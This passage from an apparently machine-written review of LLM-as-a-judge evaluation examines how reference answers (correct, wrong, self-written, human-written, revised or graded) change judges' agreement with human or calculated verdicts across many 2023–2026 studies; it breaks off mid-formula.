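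*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why the judge's own ability matters so much. It assumes that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and compares the candidate's answer with that. Suppose the judge is right with probability *c* and accepts only answers that match its own. It then accepts a correct answer with probability *c*. If there are *k* possible answers and the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability

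> (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

If a question has four options and the judge is right 70% of the time, it accepts a right answer with probability 0.70 and a wrong one with probability 0.10. A correct reference in effect raises *c* to 1. When the answer is free text, *k* is very large, so the judge should hardly ever accept a wrong answer, and nearly all its errors should be rejections of right ones. In the book-price example, GPT-4 instead accepted a wrong answer because its own answer shifted to match a candidate's. The probability model leaves out this kind of shift, which is common.

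The finance results also have a weakness as evidence about human agreement, because some of the rise in kappa may come from the judge and the experts relying on the same reference. The experts had the human-written reference in front of them when they marked the responses, and they were instructed to mark "as if the reference is correct". The judge got the same reference in the third condition. This probably matters little for a lease calculation with a verified answer, but it would matter more for an open question, where people who had not seen the reference might accept answers that differ from it.

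### Accepting too much without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues found that a human reference lowered both the judges' false positive rate (the share of incorrect answers they accept) and their false negative rate (the share of correct answers they reject). Judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers were their own than when they came from other models, especially with no reference or a self-generated one. A human reference narrowed this gap. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported something similar for free-form questions. Models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately once they had the reference, and they showed no significant preference for their own answers.

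Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found that judges tested in three languages tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, though that was the most extreme result. On the subset of answers that human annotators had marked, the changes mostly brought the judges' verdicts closer to the annotators'.

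Scores show the same tendency as verdicts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which made good responses hard to tell from mediocre ones, and they changed from one run to the next. The study's explanation is that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

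A reference reduces this leniency but may not remove it. The judges in the 2024 trivia study always had the accepted answers, and Thakur and colleagues estimated how lenient the judges still were. The estimates assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability *P*+. For GPT-4 Turbo these were 0.87 and 0.69, so it accepted about 0.13 × 0.69 = 9% of wrong answers. For Llama 2 70B they were 0.66 and 0.99, so it accepted about 34%. Of the eight judges with published estimates, only JudgeLM 7B tended to err towards "incorrect".

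Much of the remaining leniency was toward incomplete answers. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave too little, such as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Llama 3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively. The reference contained the missing details, but the judges often accepted answers without them.

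### A frontier judge in 2026

These results leave open whether stronger judges still need references. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, and two small Qwen models as judges. The 755 questions concerned research on perovskite solar cells, for example the median efficiency of a certain type of cell across all published studies. They calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, supplied 4,530 candidate answers, of which 20% were correct.

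| Judge | Reference | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

The kappa here measures agreement with calculated answers instead of human verdicts. The 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because Opus only had to compare two values. Along with the reference, it got the rule for how far a number could deviate from it, which was the same rule that had decided which answers counted as correct. Its result without a reference is more informative, because it shows that a frontier judge of late 2026 still makes many errors when it can't work out the answer itself. No model could know the median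 of hundreds of measurements from memory, and giving Opus up to eight passages from the scientific literature raised its kappa only to 0.58.

Without a reference, Opus rejected correct answers at a higher rate than it accepted wrong ones. But wrong answers were about four times as common, so most of its errors were still acceptances, which the simple model above does not predict. Opus accepted 47% of the wrong answers from one of the six systems, which could run queries on the database, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched through text. That 47% fell to 26% when Opus saw the queries and their results, and to below 1% when it was given the reference.

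Removing the reference also changed how the small judges ranked the systems. The weakest system answered from memory without searching and was right only 4% of the time. Without a reference, both Qwen judges ranked it first, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of its wrong answers. The judges were much more lenient towards one system than towards the others, so their errors did not cancel out in the ranking. With the reference, Opus ranked all six systems correctly.

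### When the reference itself is wrong

The faulty MT-Bench references show that a wrong reference is a realistic problem. To measure the damage, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and compared five conditions. The wrong references were human-written answers that people had edited to change the final result while keeping the style. The random ones belonged to other questions. These are the kappas for all five judges together:

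| Reference | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by experts | 0.61 |
| Random, from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the first two results overlap, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it. A random reference made no clear difference. Judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none, rejecting many correct responses but accepting few incorrect ones.

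A judge that always followed the wrong references would have marked almost every response as incorrect. Its kappa would be about 0, since a rater who always gives the same verdict can't agree with anyone beyond chance. The actual kappa of 0.21 is between 0 and the 0.46 without a reference, which suggests the judges followed the wrong references part of the time.

A reference can also mislead by being incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers that judges had marked right or wrong against references. The judges wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out something acceptable. The study also examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels counted as incorrect but human annotators considered factually correct. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on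 average, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 when given retrieved facts instead. Matching the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but failing to match it was weaker evidence that the answer was wrong.

### Does the judge follow a reference it disagrees with?

The prompts in the finance study stated that the reference was always correct, but judges given wrong references still accepted some responses that contradicted them. In most of these cases, the judge wrongly reported that the reference and the response agreed. In several others, GPT-4o identified the reference as wrong and overruled it despite the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues saw this only with GPT-4o. One wrong reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity, which pays out a regular income, and an IRA, an American retirement savings account. GPT-4o listed the errors in the reference and rightly marked Phi-4's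 response as correct.

This can happen without anyone planting an error. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash against the references and found only one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The reference assumed that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate explained that the boy and girl have no names in the story, and Gemini accepted this as a good answer to the more obvious reading of the question.

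In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found that some judges sometimes marked a candidate answer as incorrect even when it repeated a reference answer word for word. Several judges also accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as answers to trivia questions. Llama 2 70B did this often, although it agreed with people fairly well on ordinary answers. The researchers suspect that when a candidate answer is irrelevant, a judge may grade the reference instead, but they did not test this.

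Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested the conflict directly with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. For each question, they paired the original reference and a false one with sentence-length candidate answers written to match each, giving four combinations. The judge should accept a candidate that matches the reference in the prompt and reject one that doesn't, even when the reference is false. The false references were either random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, or plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The researchers kept only false references that conflicted with the judges' own answers.

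On science questions, the share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

| Judge | True reference | Random false reference | True reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
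| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The true-reference results appear twice because each type of false reference came with its own candidates. With a false reference, a judge that always followed it would score 100%, one that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored it and relied on the true answer would score 0%. GPT-4o's 49.8% is therefore a severe failure. The judges' most common error was to reject a candidate that gave the same answer as the false reference.

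Several results suggest that the judge lost accuracy because the reference conflicted with what it had learned in training. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also small for facts that change quickly, and larger when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Some of the random references were absurd, such as one that gave Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. A human marker might well treat such a reference as a mistake in the answer key. The plausible references reduced accuracy less.

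Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and persists in larger models. Their results support the claim about model size better than the claim that the limitation is fundamental. Qwen 2.5 32B followed false references less reliably than the 7B version. But Qwen3 30B lost 49 points without reasoning and 14 with it, and GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any of the four datasets. A firmer instruction to follow the reference also reduced GPT-4o's losses but did not eliminate them. The failure seems typical of judges that answer without reasoning first, as most did in 2023 and 2024.

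### Judges that follow a false reference too readily

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Judges Follow the Reference*. They studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses another program, such as the ID of a car to rent. Here a reference is any text in the prompt that gives the expected value. In one test of 257 cases, the researchers placed the correct value in a list of eight entries, then cut the list short so that the judge saw a wrong value but not the correct one. All four judges, the largest being Qwen3.8-27B, tended to prefer the wrong value, scoring the correct one higher in only 27% to 40% of comparisons. The three judges that could then read the uncut text almost always ranked the correct value higher.

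In another test, the judges saw 59 wrong values alongside passages from the agent's earlier work in which those values happened to appear. The passages did not show that the values were right for the current task. Three of the judges still accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2.

The two studies' results are compatible if a judge's resistance to a wrong reference depends on what it has learned about the subject. A model has learned a good deal about chemistry, so a false reference on a chemistry question conflicts with what it has learned. It has learned nothing about the ID of a particular rental car, so it has no basis for rejecting the value in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' results for quickly changing facts are also consistent with this explanation. However, neither study tested it across both kinds of question, and the language models that Ma and colleagues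 used as judges all ran with reasoning turned off.

If the explanation is right, wrong references do the most harm on the questions where references are most useful. The judge may detect an error in the reference if it can answer the question itself, as GPT-4o did with the annuities. Otherwise it can't detect the error and will reject correct answers that differ from the reference. High agreement on easy questions would then be poor evidence that the references for hard questions are correct.

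Ma and colleagues also found that judges without a reference can reject correct answers. On two of their three test sets, the judges accepted correct values 23 to 36 percentage points less often when the visible conversation didn't contain them. Opus also rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers when it had no reference. Judges without a reference can therefore accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and which error is more common depends on the judge and the task.

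### Questions with several good answers

Nearly all the gains so far come from questions with one correct answer. Recent results for other tasks are weaker and sometimes negative. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 decision models, which return a verdict without writing out their reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, a reference answer brought 11 of them to 90–93% accuracy, statistically level with a much larger Opus model. The small model Kev-4B reached 88%.

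On RewardBench 2, where many items have no single correct answer, 11 of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist of requirements. On items that test whether a response obeys precise instructions, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A response can meet every requirement and still look nothing like the reference. These results compare two kinds of help, so they do not show that a reference is worse than no help.

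*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its judge had to detect false answers in 500 question-and-answer pairs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers, was 0.65 with only the question and answer, 0.85 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.92 with a reference answer in place of that knowledge. The study notes that part of the last result is automatic, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference.

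The same study had the judge look for errors in 310 summaries, using a good summary as the reference. With the reference, the judge marked more correct sentences as wrong. The study concludes from this that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for harm is thin. The increase in these mistakes was statistically significant under one scoring method (*p* = 0.047) but not under the other (*p* = 0.133).

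On another open-ended task, the reference made little difference. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help with language teaching, compared three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) with human raters on 48 tasks. Overall, the prompt with a reference did as well as the plain prompt or slightly better, though the best single result, a kappa of 0.75, came from DeepSeek with a reference. A third prompt, which combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning, did worse than both. The tasks came with 875 specific criteria for the judges to check, so the reference may have added little information.

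## Does it matter who wrote the reference and how the judge is told to use it?

References seem to help less when a question has several good answers, but the studies that found this gave their judges different instructions. It is not obvious how a judge should use a reference that is only one of many good answers. The judge could check facts against it, use it to see how good an answer can be, or pick the candidate that resembles it most.

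### Instructions for using the reference

Early prompts mostly let the judge decide how to use the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) labelled it "a reference output generated by a strong AI assistant" and gave no instructions for using it. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) told the judge to consult a human-written answer when checking whether a candidate response followed the instruction, sounded natural and was factually correct.

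Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, consider even this too vague and offer two prompts for pairwise judging that are more explicit. With the first, RefEval, the judge decides which of two outputs follows the instruction better, using a reference presented as an effective and factually correct example. The judge must check facts against the reference, work out why it succeeds, and "compare how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output". It must also mark down content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output".

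The second prompt, RefMatch, gives the judge a different goal: "determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." The judge must first decide which parts of the reference are essential, and must not count shared words or formatting if the output doesn't follow the instruction.

Both prompts could lead the judge to penalize a good answer for differing from the reference. In the concentration example, a judge that took them literally would mark the candidate down for the advice to leave your phone in another room, because the reference doesn't mention phones.

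Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4o wrote the references. Eleven less capable models from 2024, all with downloadable weights, judged each pair in both orders. These are the average accuracies over the judges and datasets:

| Prompt | Reference written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, basic | None | 72.3% |
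| Zeng and colleagues, with reference | The judge | 73.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues, with reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues, basic | None | 72.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, with reference | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, basic | None | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues emphasize RefEval's 6.8-point gain over the weakest prompt in the table. Their own reference-free prompt is a better baseline because it shares most of RefEval's wording, and RefEval's gain over it is 5.4 points. With the older prompts, a GPT-4o reference added only about 2 points. The prompt's wording therefore seems to matter at least as much as having a reference.

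It is less clear which part of the wording helps. A variant called RefEval-Rules also tells the judge to use the reference as a model of success, but combines this with the general rules from Zeng and colleagues' prompt, and it reached only 75.2%. Explicitly telling the judge to use the reference is evidently not enough, and the study did not test RefEval's other instructions by removing them one at a time.

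The gain also varies by dataset. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 70.9% with the new reference-free prompt to 76.7% with RefEval, but Lyu and colleagues' prompt reached 76.5% without a reference. RefEval's advantage was clearer on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, where it scored 74.9%, compared with 71.5% for the best reference-free prompt.

### Weak judges gain the most

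The average hides large differences between the 11 judges:

| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
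| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |

The three best judges hardly changed, and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse, although the study's text reports a significant improvement for every model. The individual judges' changes average 4.2 points, less than the 5.4 in the overall results.

With references it had written itself, GPT-4o went from 86.8% to 87.6% using RefEval, but dropped to 84.6% using RefMatch. Picking the answer closest to the reference helps an unreliable judge, but a strong judge does worse when it has to do this instead of judging which answer is better.

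GPT-4o judged more accurately without references than any of the 11 judges did with GPT-4o's references, so an evaluator who can afford GPT-4o would get more accurate verdicts by using it as the judge. References save money because each one serves every comparison for a question. When Shi and colleagues used the method to train models, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 references for about $40, and small judges used them in 600,000 comparisons.

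The pattern was similar for pointwise judging, in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 and the higher-scoring answer won. A reference raised the average for the 11 judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%.

References also raised agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. Some of this increase comes from better judging, but judges that all read the same reference can also make the same mistakes, so higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

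### References and scoring criteria

A reference is worth less when the prompt already explains how to score. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a pointwise prompt that contained criteria written for each task, a description of every score from 1 to 5, and a reference presented as an answer worth 5. They then removed the reference, the criteria or both. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, and each score was the mean of five runs. The correlations with human scores were:

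| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Criteria only | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Reference only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Removing the criteria hurt more than removing the reference. Their benefits also overlap, since the reference added less when the judge had criteria. For GPT-4o, the reference added 0.10 without criteria and 0.03 with them. For Llama, it added 0.21 without criteria and 0.06 with them. The small effect of references in L2-Bench fits this pattern.

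Yamauchi and colleagues also shortened the criteria and found that describing only scores 1 and 5 gave about the same correlation as describing all five, so these judges apparently did not need descriptions of the middle scores. Removing the reference made the judges' scores agree less with people's, but did not make them less consistent from run to run.

### References written by the judge

The easiest way to get a reference is to have the judge write it. Zeng and colleagues tested this in 2023 on LLMBar, their set of 419 response pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the bad response is meant to mislead the judge. Most of these misleading responses answer a slightly different instruction, often in a more polished style than the correct response. Two of the researchers who had not built the set agreed on 94% of a sample, so the pairs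 have much clearer winners than most preference data.

GPT-4 averaged 77.2% with a basic prompt. Adding a few general rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of other qualities, raised this to 83.7%, and then adding a self-generated reference raised it to 85.2%. The whole gain from the reference came from the misleading pairs, since GPT-4 scored 95.5% on the 100 ordinary pairs both with and without it. Having a direct answer to the real instruction may make it easier to notice that one response has answered something else.

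In Shi and colleagues' 2026 test, replacing the judge's own reference with one from GPT-4o, a stronger reference writer, raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points with the older prompt, which didn't tell judges how to use the reference. On the misleading pairs, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.7% to 66.3%.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how judging changes when the judge writes its own reference. They had 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark other models' answers on 21 tasks. The judges tended to accept too many answers, so they did well on correct answers and badly on wrong ones. After the researchers allowed for this, a judge's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to mark another model's answer to it.

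When the judge's own answer was the reference, the correlation between answering ability and judging ability rose by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluators who use this method can choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But a stronger correlation does not mean better judging. A judge that relies on its own answer judges better on questions it can answer and worse on the others, as GPT-4o did with the finance questions, and both effects strengthen the correlation.

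### Weaker models as writers

To see how good the writer has to be, Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two much smaller models. These are the accuracies with RefEval on four of the five datasets:

| Reference written by | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Nobody (no reference) | 83.2% | 71.0% |

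The study's text compares the Llama results with a baseline of 80.3%, but that is Llama's score on the misleading LLMBar pairs alone, so the comparison overstates how much references from weaker models helped. Against the correct baseline, references by Mistral Nemo added 1.8 points and references by Tulu 2 added 0.2. The margin of error for one judge is about 2 points either way, so neither gain is certain.

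Even so, the weaker references did no harm on average, and Mistral Nemo's were nearly as useful as GPT-4o's, although Mistral Nemo was one of the worst judges in the study. A model can apparently write a helpful reference without being able to tell which of two answers is better.

### References edited by a person

GPT-4o gained little from its own references, which contained only what it could have produced while judging. To test whether better references would help, Shi and colleagues chose 23 misleading LLMBar pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its own reference. One of the researchers rewrote those 23 references after reading only the instructions. The other 296 stayed the same.

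| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o references | With 23 edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The editing added between 1.6 and 1.9 points, or about five or six pairs out of 319. The result means little for GPT-4o because it had misjudged all 23 pairs. Almost any change to the references was more likely to help than to hurt, and a second attempt by GPT-4o might have worked too. Elsewhere, the study reports 88.9% for GPT-4o on the same dataset with unedited references, which is higher than its score with the edited ones. The gains for the other three judges are better evidence because the researchers did not choose the pairs based on those judges' mistakes.

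### References written by people

Lyu and colleagues used references that people had written from scratch. They collected 438 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to questions about tables of numbers, and had four people compare each of 1,752 pairs of model responses without seeing the references. A rise in agreement between these people and the judges therefore cannot come from both consulting the same text, as it could in the finance study.

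The researchers compared each judge with the majority of three people at a time, and each person with the majority of the other three. The average agreement rate for people was 67.0%. The judges' rates changed as follows when they received the human reference:

| Judge | All 11 categories | Questions about a given text | Writing, such as poems | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% to 62.6% | 54.8% to 63.1% | 66.6% to 65.6% | 60.0% to 60.1% |
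| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% to 66.4% | 63.6% to 67.8% | 63.9% to 63.1% | 65.5% to 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% to 67.9% | 64.8% to 73.0% | 64.1% to 70.3% | 65.3% to 62.5% |
| Small Llama 3.1 | 58.7% to 56.8% | 49.5% to 47.2% | 56.1% to 53.1% | 59.9% to 56.5% |

Three judges improved overall, but the smallest one tested got worse. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use a reference. Yet models about as small gained the most in the 2026 study. The two studies used different prompts, references and datasets, so comparing them doesn't show which of these caused the different results.

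The gains were largest where an answer is easy to verify. In brainstorming, the category closest to the question about concentration, no judge gained more than 0.1 points and two lost about 3. With a reference, Llama 3.1 70B also did worse on open questions, summaries and fact-checking.

This affects how far the RefEval results apply. Shi and colleagues used only five of this dataset's 11 categories, and human references had helped Llama 3.1 70B in all five. They left out brainstorming and open questions, partly because those are more subjective. From a dataset of summaries, they kept only the pairs on which all human raters agreed. The evidence that RefEval works is therefore much stronger for open-ended tasks where one answer is clearly better than for tasks where people's preferences differ.

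Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write references for the same instructions. All four judges agreed with people more often when they had the human references. But when the judges compared the human answers with the models' answers, they strongly preferred the models'. A judge can evidently benefit from a reference that it would rank below the candidates. Lyu and colleagues think the judges favor the style of model-written text and overlook other qualities, which the human answer may help them notice.

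ROUGE and a similarity measure based on a small language model did better with GPT-4 Turbo's references than with human ones. Models write in similar ways, so their answers overlap more with each other than with a person's. The best reference for a similarity measure may not be the best one for an LLM judge.

### Long-form writing

Human references have no such clear advantage in *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,302 Chinese writing tasks that range from fiction to contracts. *HoWToBench* uses the reference to set the middle of a ten-point scale. On most features, a candidate scores 5 to 7 if it is comparable to the reference, lower if it is worse, and higher if it is better.

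They had a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same 300 tasks with different references or with none. Each judge used a simple prompt, a prompt with detailed criteria, and a method called Tree-of-Writing, which scores features such as logic and language separately and combines them with weights set for each task. The results are Pearson correlations between the judge's average scores for nine models and the human averages:

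| Judge and prompt | No reference | Human | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, simple | 0.592 | 0.688 | 0.477 | 0.723 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek, criteria | 0.452 | 0.585 | 0.451 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.714 | 0.748 | 0.607 | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| Gemini, simple | 0.697 | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Gemini, criteria | 0.423 | 0.716 | 0.580 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
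| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.749 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.528 | 0.552 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that human references achieve significantly higher agreement, but their table doesn't support this. Human references score higher than model-written ones in only 9 of 18 comparisons, and every column averages between 0.59 and 0.61, including the one with no reference. The human-reference average is pulled down by one low score, 0.160 for Gemini's simple prompt. Without that row, human references average 0.69 and the three models' references average 0.57 to 0.64.

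Nine models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation of 0.6 across nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Models also wrote some of the "human" references. Experts compared each original text with three model-written versions, and in 137 of the 1,302 tasks they preferred a model's version, which then became the reference.

### Turning the candidate into its own reference

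A good reference can still mislead a judge if it takes a different approach from the candidate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, avoid this by writing a new reference for every candidate. A model receives the candidate *y*, the instruction *x* and the criterion *a*, and improves the candidate. The improved version becomes the reference *r*, and the judge then gives the original a score *s*:

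> *r* = Revise(*y*, *x*, *a*)
>
> *s* = Judge(*y*, *x*, *a*, *r*)

For a pair of answers, the method picks one at random to revise and shows the reviser the other as imperfect guidance.

One of their examples asks for the right word group for "Happy, Joyful". The first response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the second is "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the words are synonyms. With that answer as the reference, GPT-4 faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and preferred the first. With the revised reference, "Emotions", GPT-4 chose the second response, as people had.

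The table below shows GPT-4's results in 2024. The first four rows are Kendall's tau, with human-written texts as the fixed references. The last three are accuracy on pairs, with GPT-4's own answers as the references. AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions.

| Task | No reference | Fixed reference | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Translation | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
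| Descriptions of data | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Stories | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

Human references lowered agreement on stories, and the drop was much larger for a Llama 3.1 8B judge trained for the task, from 0.26 to 0.09. Using revised candidates as references avoided this loss but was barely better than using no reference. On LLMBar, where Zhang and colleagues suggest that each instruction has essentially one right response, GPT-4's direct answer worked slightly better as a reference than the revised candidate.

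They explain these results by how similar the reference is to the candidate. On a measure of similarity in meaning, human references scored 65 for translation, where they helped, and 13 for stories, where they did harm. Revision raised the score for stories to 28. Similarity is probably not the only cause, since the tasks differ in other ways, but it fits the finding that references help most on questions with one answer.

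Revision needs an extra model call for every candidate or pair, while a fixed reference needs one per question. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. GPT-4 judged each pair three times without a reference, and its majority verdicts scored 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9% on the three sets of pairs, below the results with revised references on every set.

When the judge compares two responses, however, the reviser may already have chosen between them. In the word-group example, the revised reference is identical to the second response, so the judge had little left to decide. The method may work partly because the reviser compares the responses before the judge does. In that case, a reviser with poor judgment would mislead the judge.

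### Using several references

Using more than one reference is another way to allow for different good answers. Shi and colleagues collected references from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each one, used alone, improved the average accuracy of the 11 judges. They also combined references by voting: a judge compared the same two answers several times, each time with a different reference, and the majority verdict counted.

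On four datasets, voting raised RefEval from 78.2% to 78.9% and RefMatch from 77.0% to 77.9%. In a separate analysis, the average was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Using five references instead of one requires five times as many judge calls and adds less than one point, and three references already provide nearly all of that gain.

Putting three references into a single prompt takes less compute but seemed to work less well. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge was told to choose the answer more similar to the three references overall, and 74.8% when it was told to choose the answer that best matched any one of them. RefMatch with a single reference had reached 77.0%.

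The results for each dataset suggest a different explanation for the first of these prompts:

| Dataset | RefMatch, one reference | Overall similarity to three |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| MT-Bench | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | 72.9% | 73.6% |

The prompt with three references did better on three of the four datasets and worse only on the misleading pairs. But it lacked RefMatch's rules against extra content and superficial similarity, which help most on those pairs. The missing rules may therefore have caused the worse result, but the study did not test three references with the rules included. All of these references were meant to be good answers, unlike those in a graded reference list.

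## How does ranking an answer within a list of good and bad answers work?

A graded reference list contains weak answers as well as good ones. In LINKAGE, the method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, the judge decides where the candidate belongs in such a list, and that position serves as the score. The method has five steps:

1. Take answers to the question that people have already graded, with the same number from each grade.
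2. Sort them from best to worst.
3. Put the question, the sorted list and one candidate into a prompt.
4. Ask the judge for the candidate's position, from 1 (best) to 5 if there are four references.
5. Do the same for every other candidate, using the same list, and rank the candidates by position.

If nobody has graded any answers to the question, a language model can write the list. The idea of ranking within a list comes from search engines, where developers trained ranking software first on single documents, then on pairs and finally on whole lists.

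### Three ways to use the same references

Yang and colleagues compared LINKAGE with two other ways of using a graded list. In the formulas below, *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the wordings of the three prompts, *q* is the question, *c* the candidate, *R* the whole list and *r*ⱼ one reference from it:

> Pointwise: score(*c*) = *f*(*P*₁, *q*, *c*, *R*)
>
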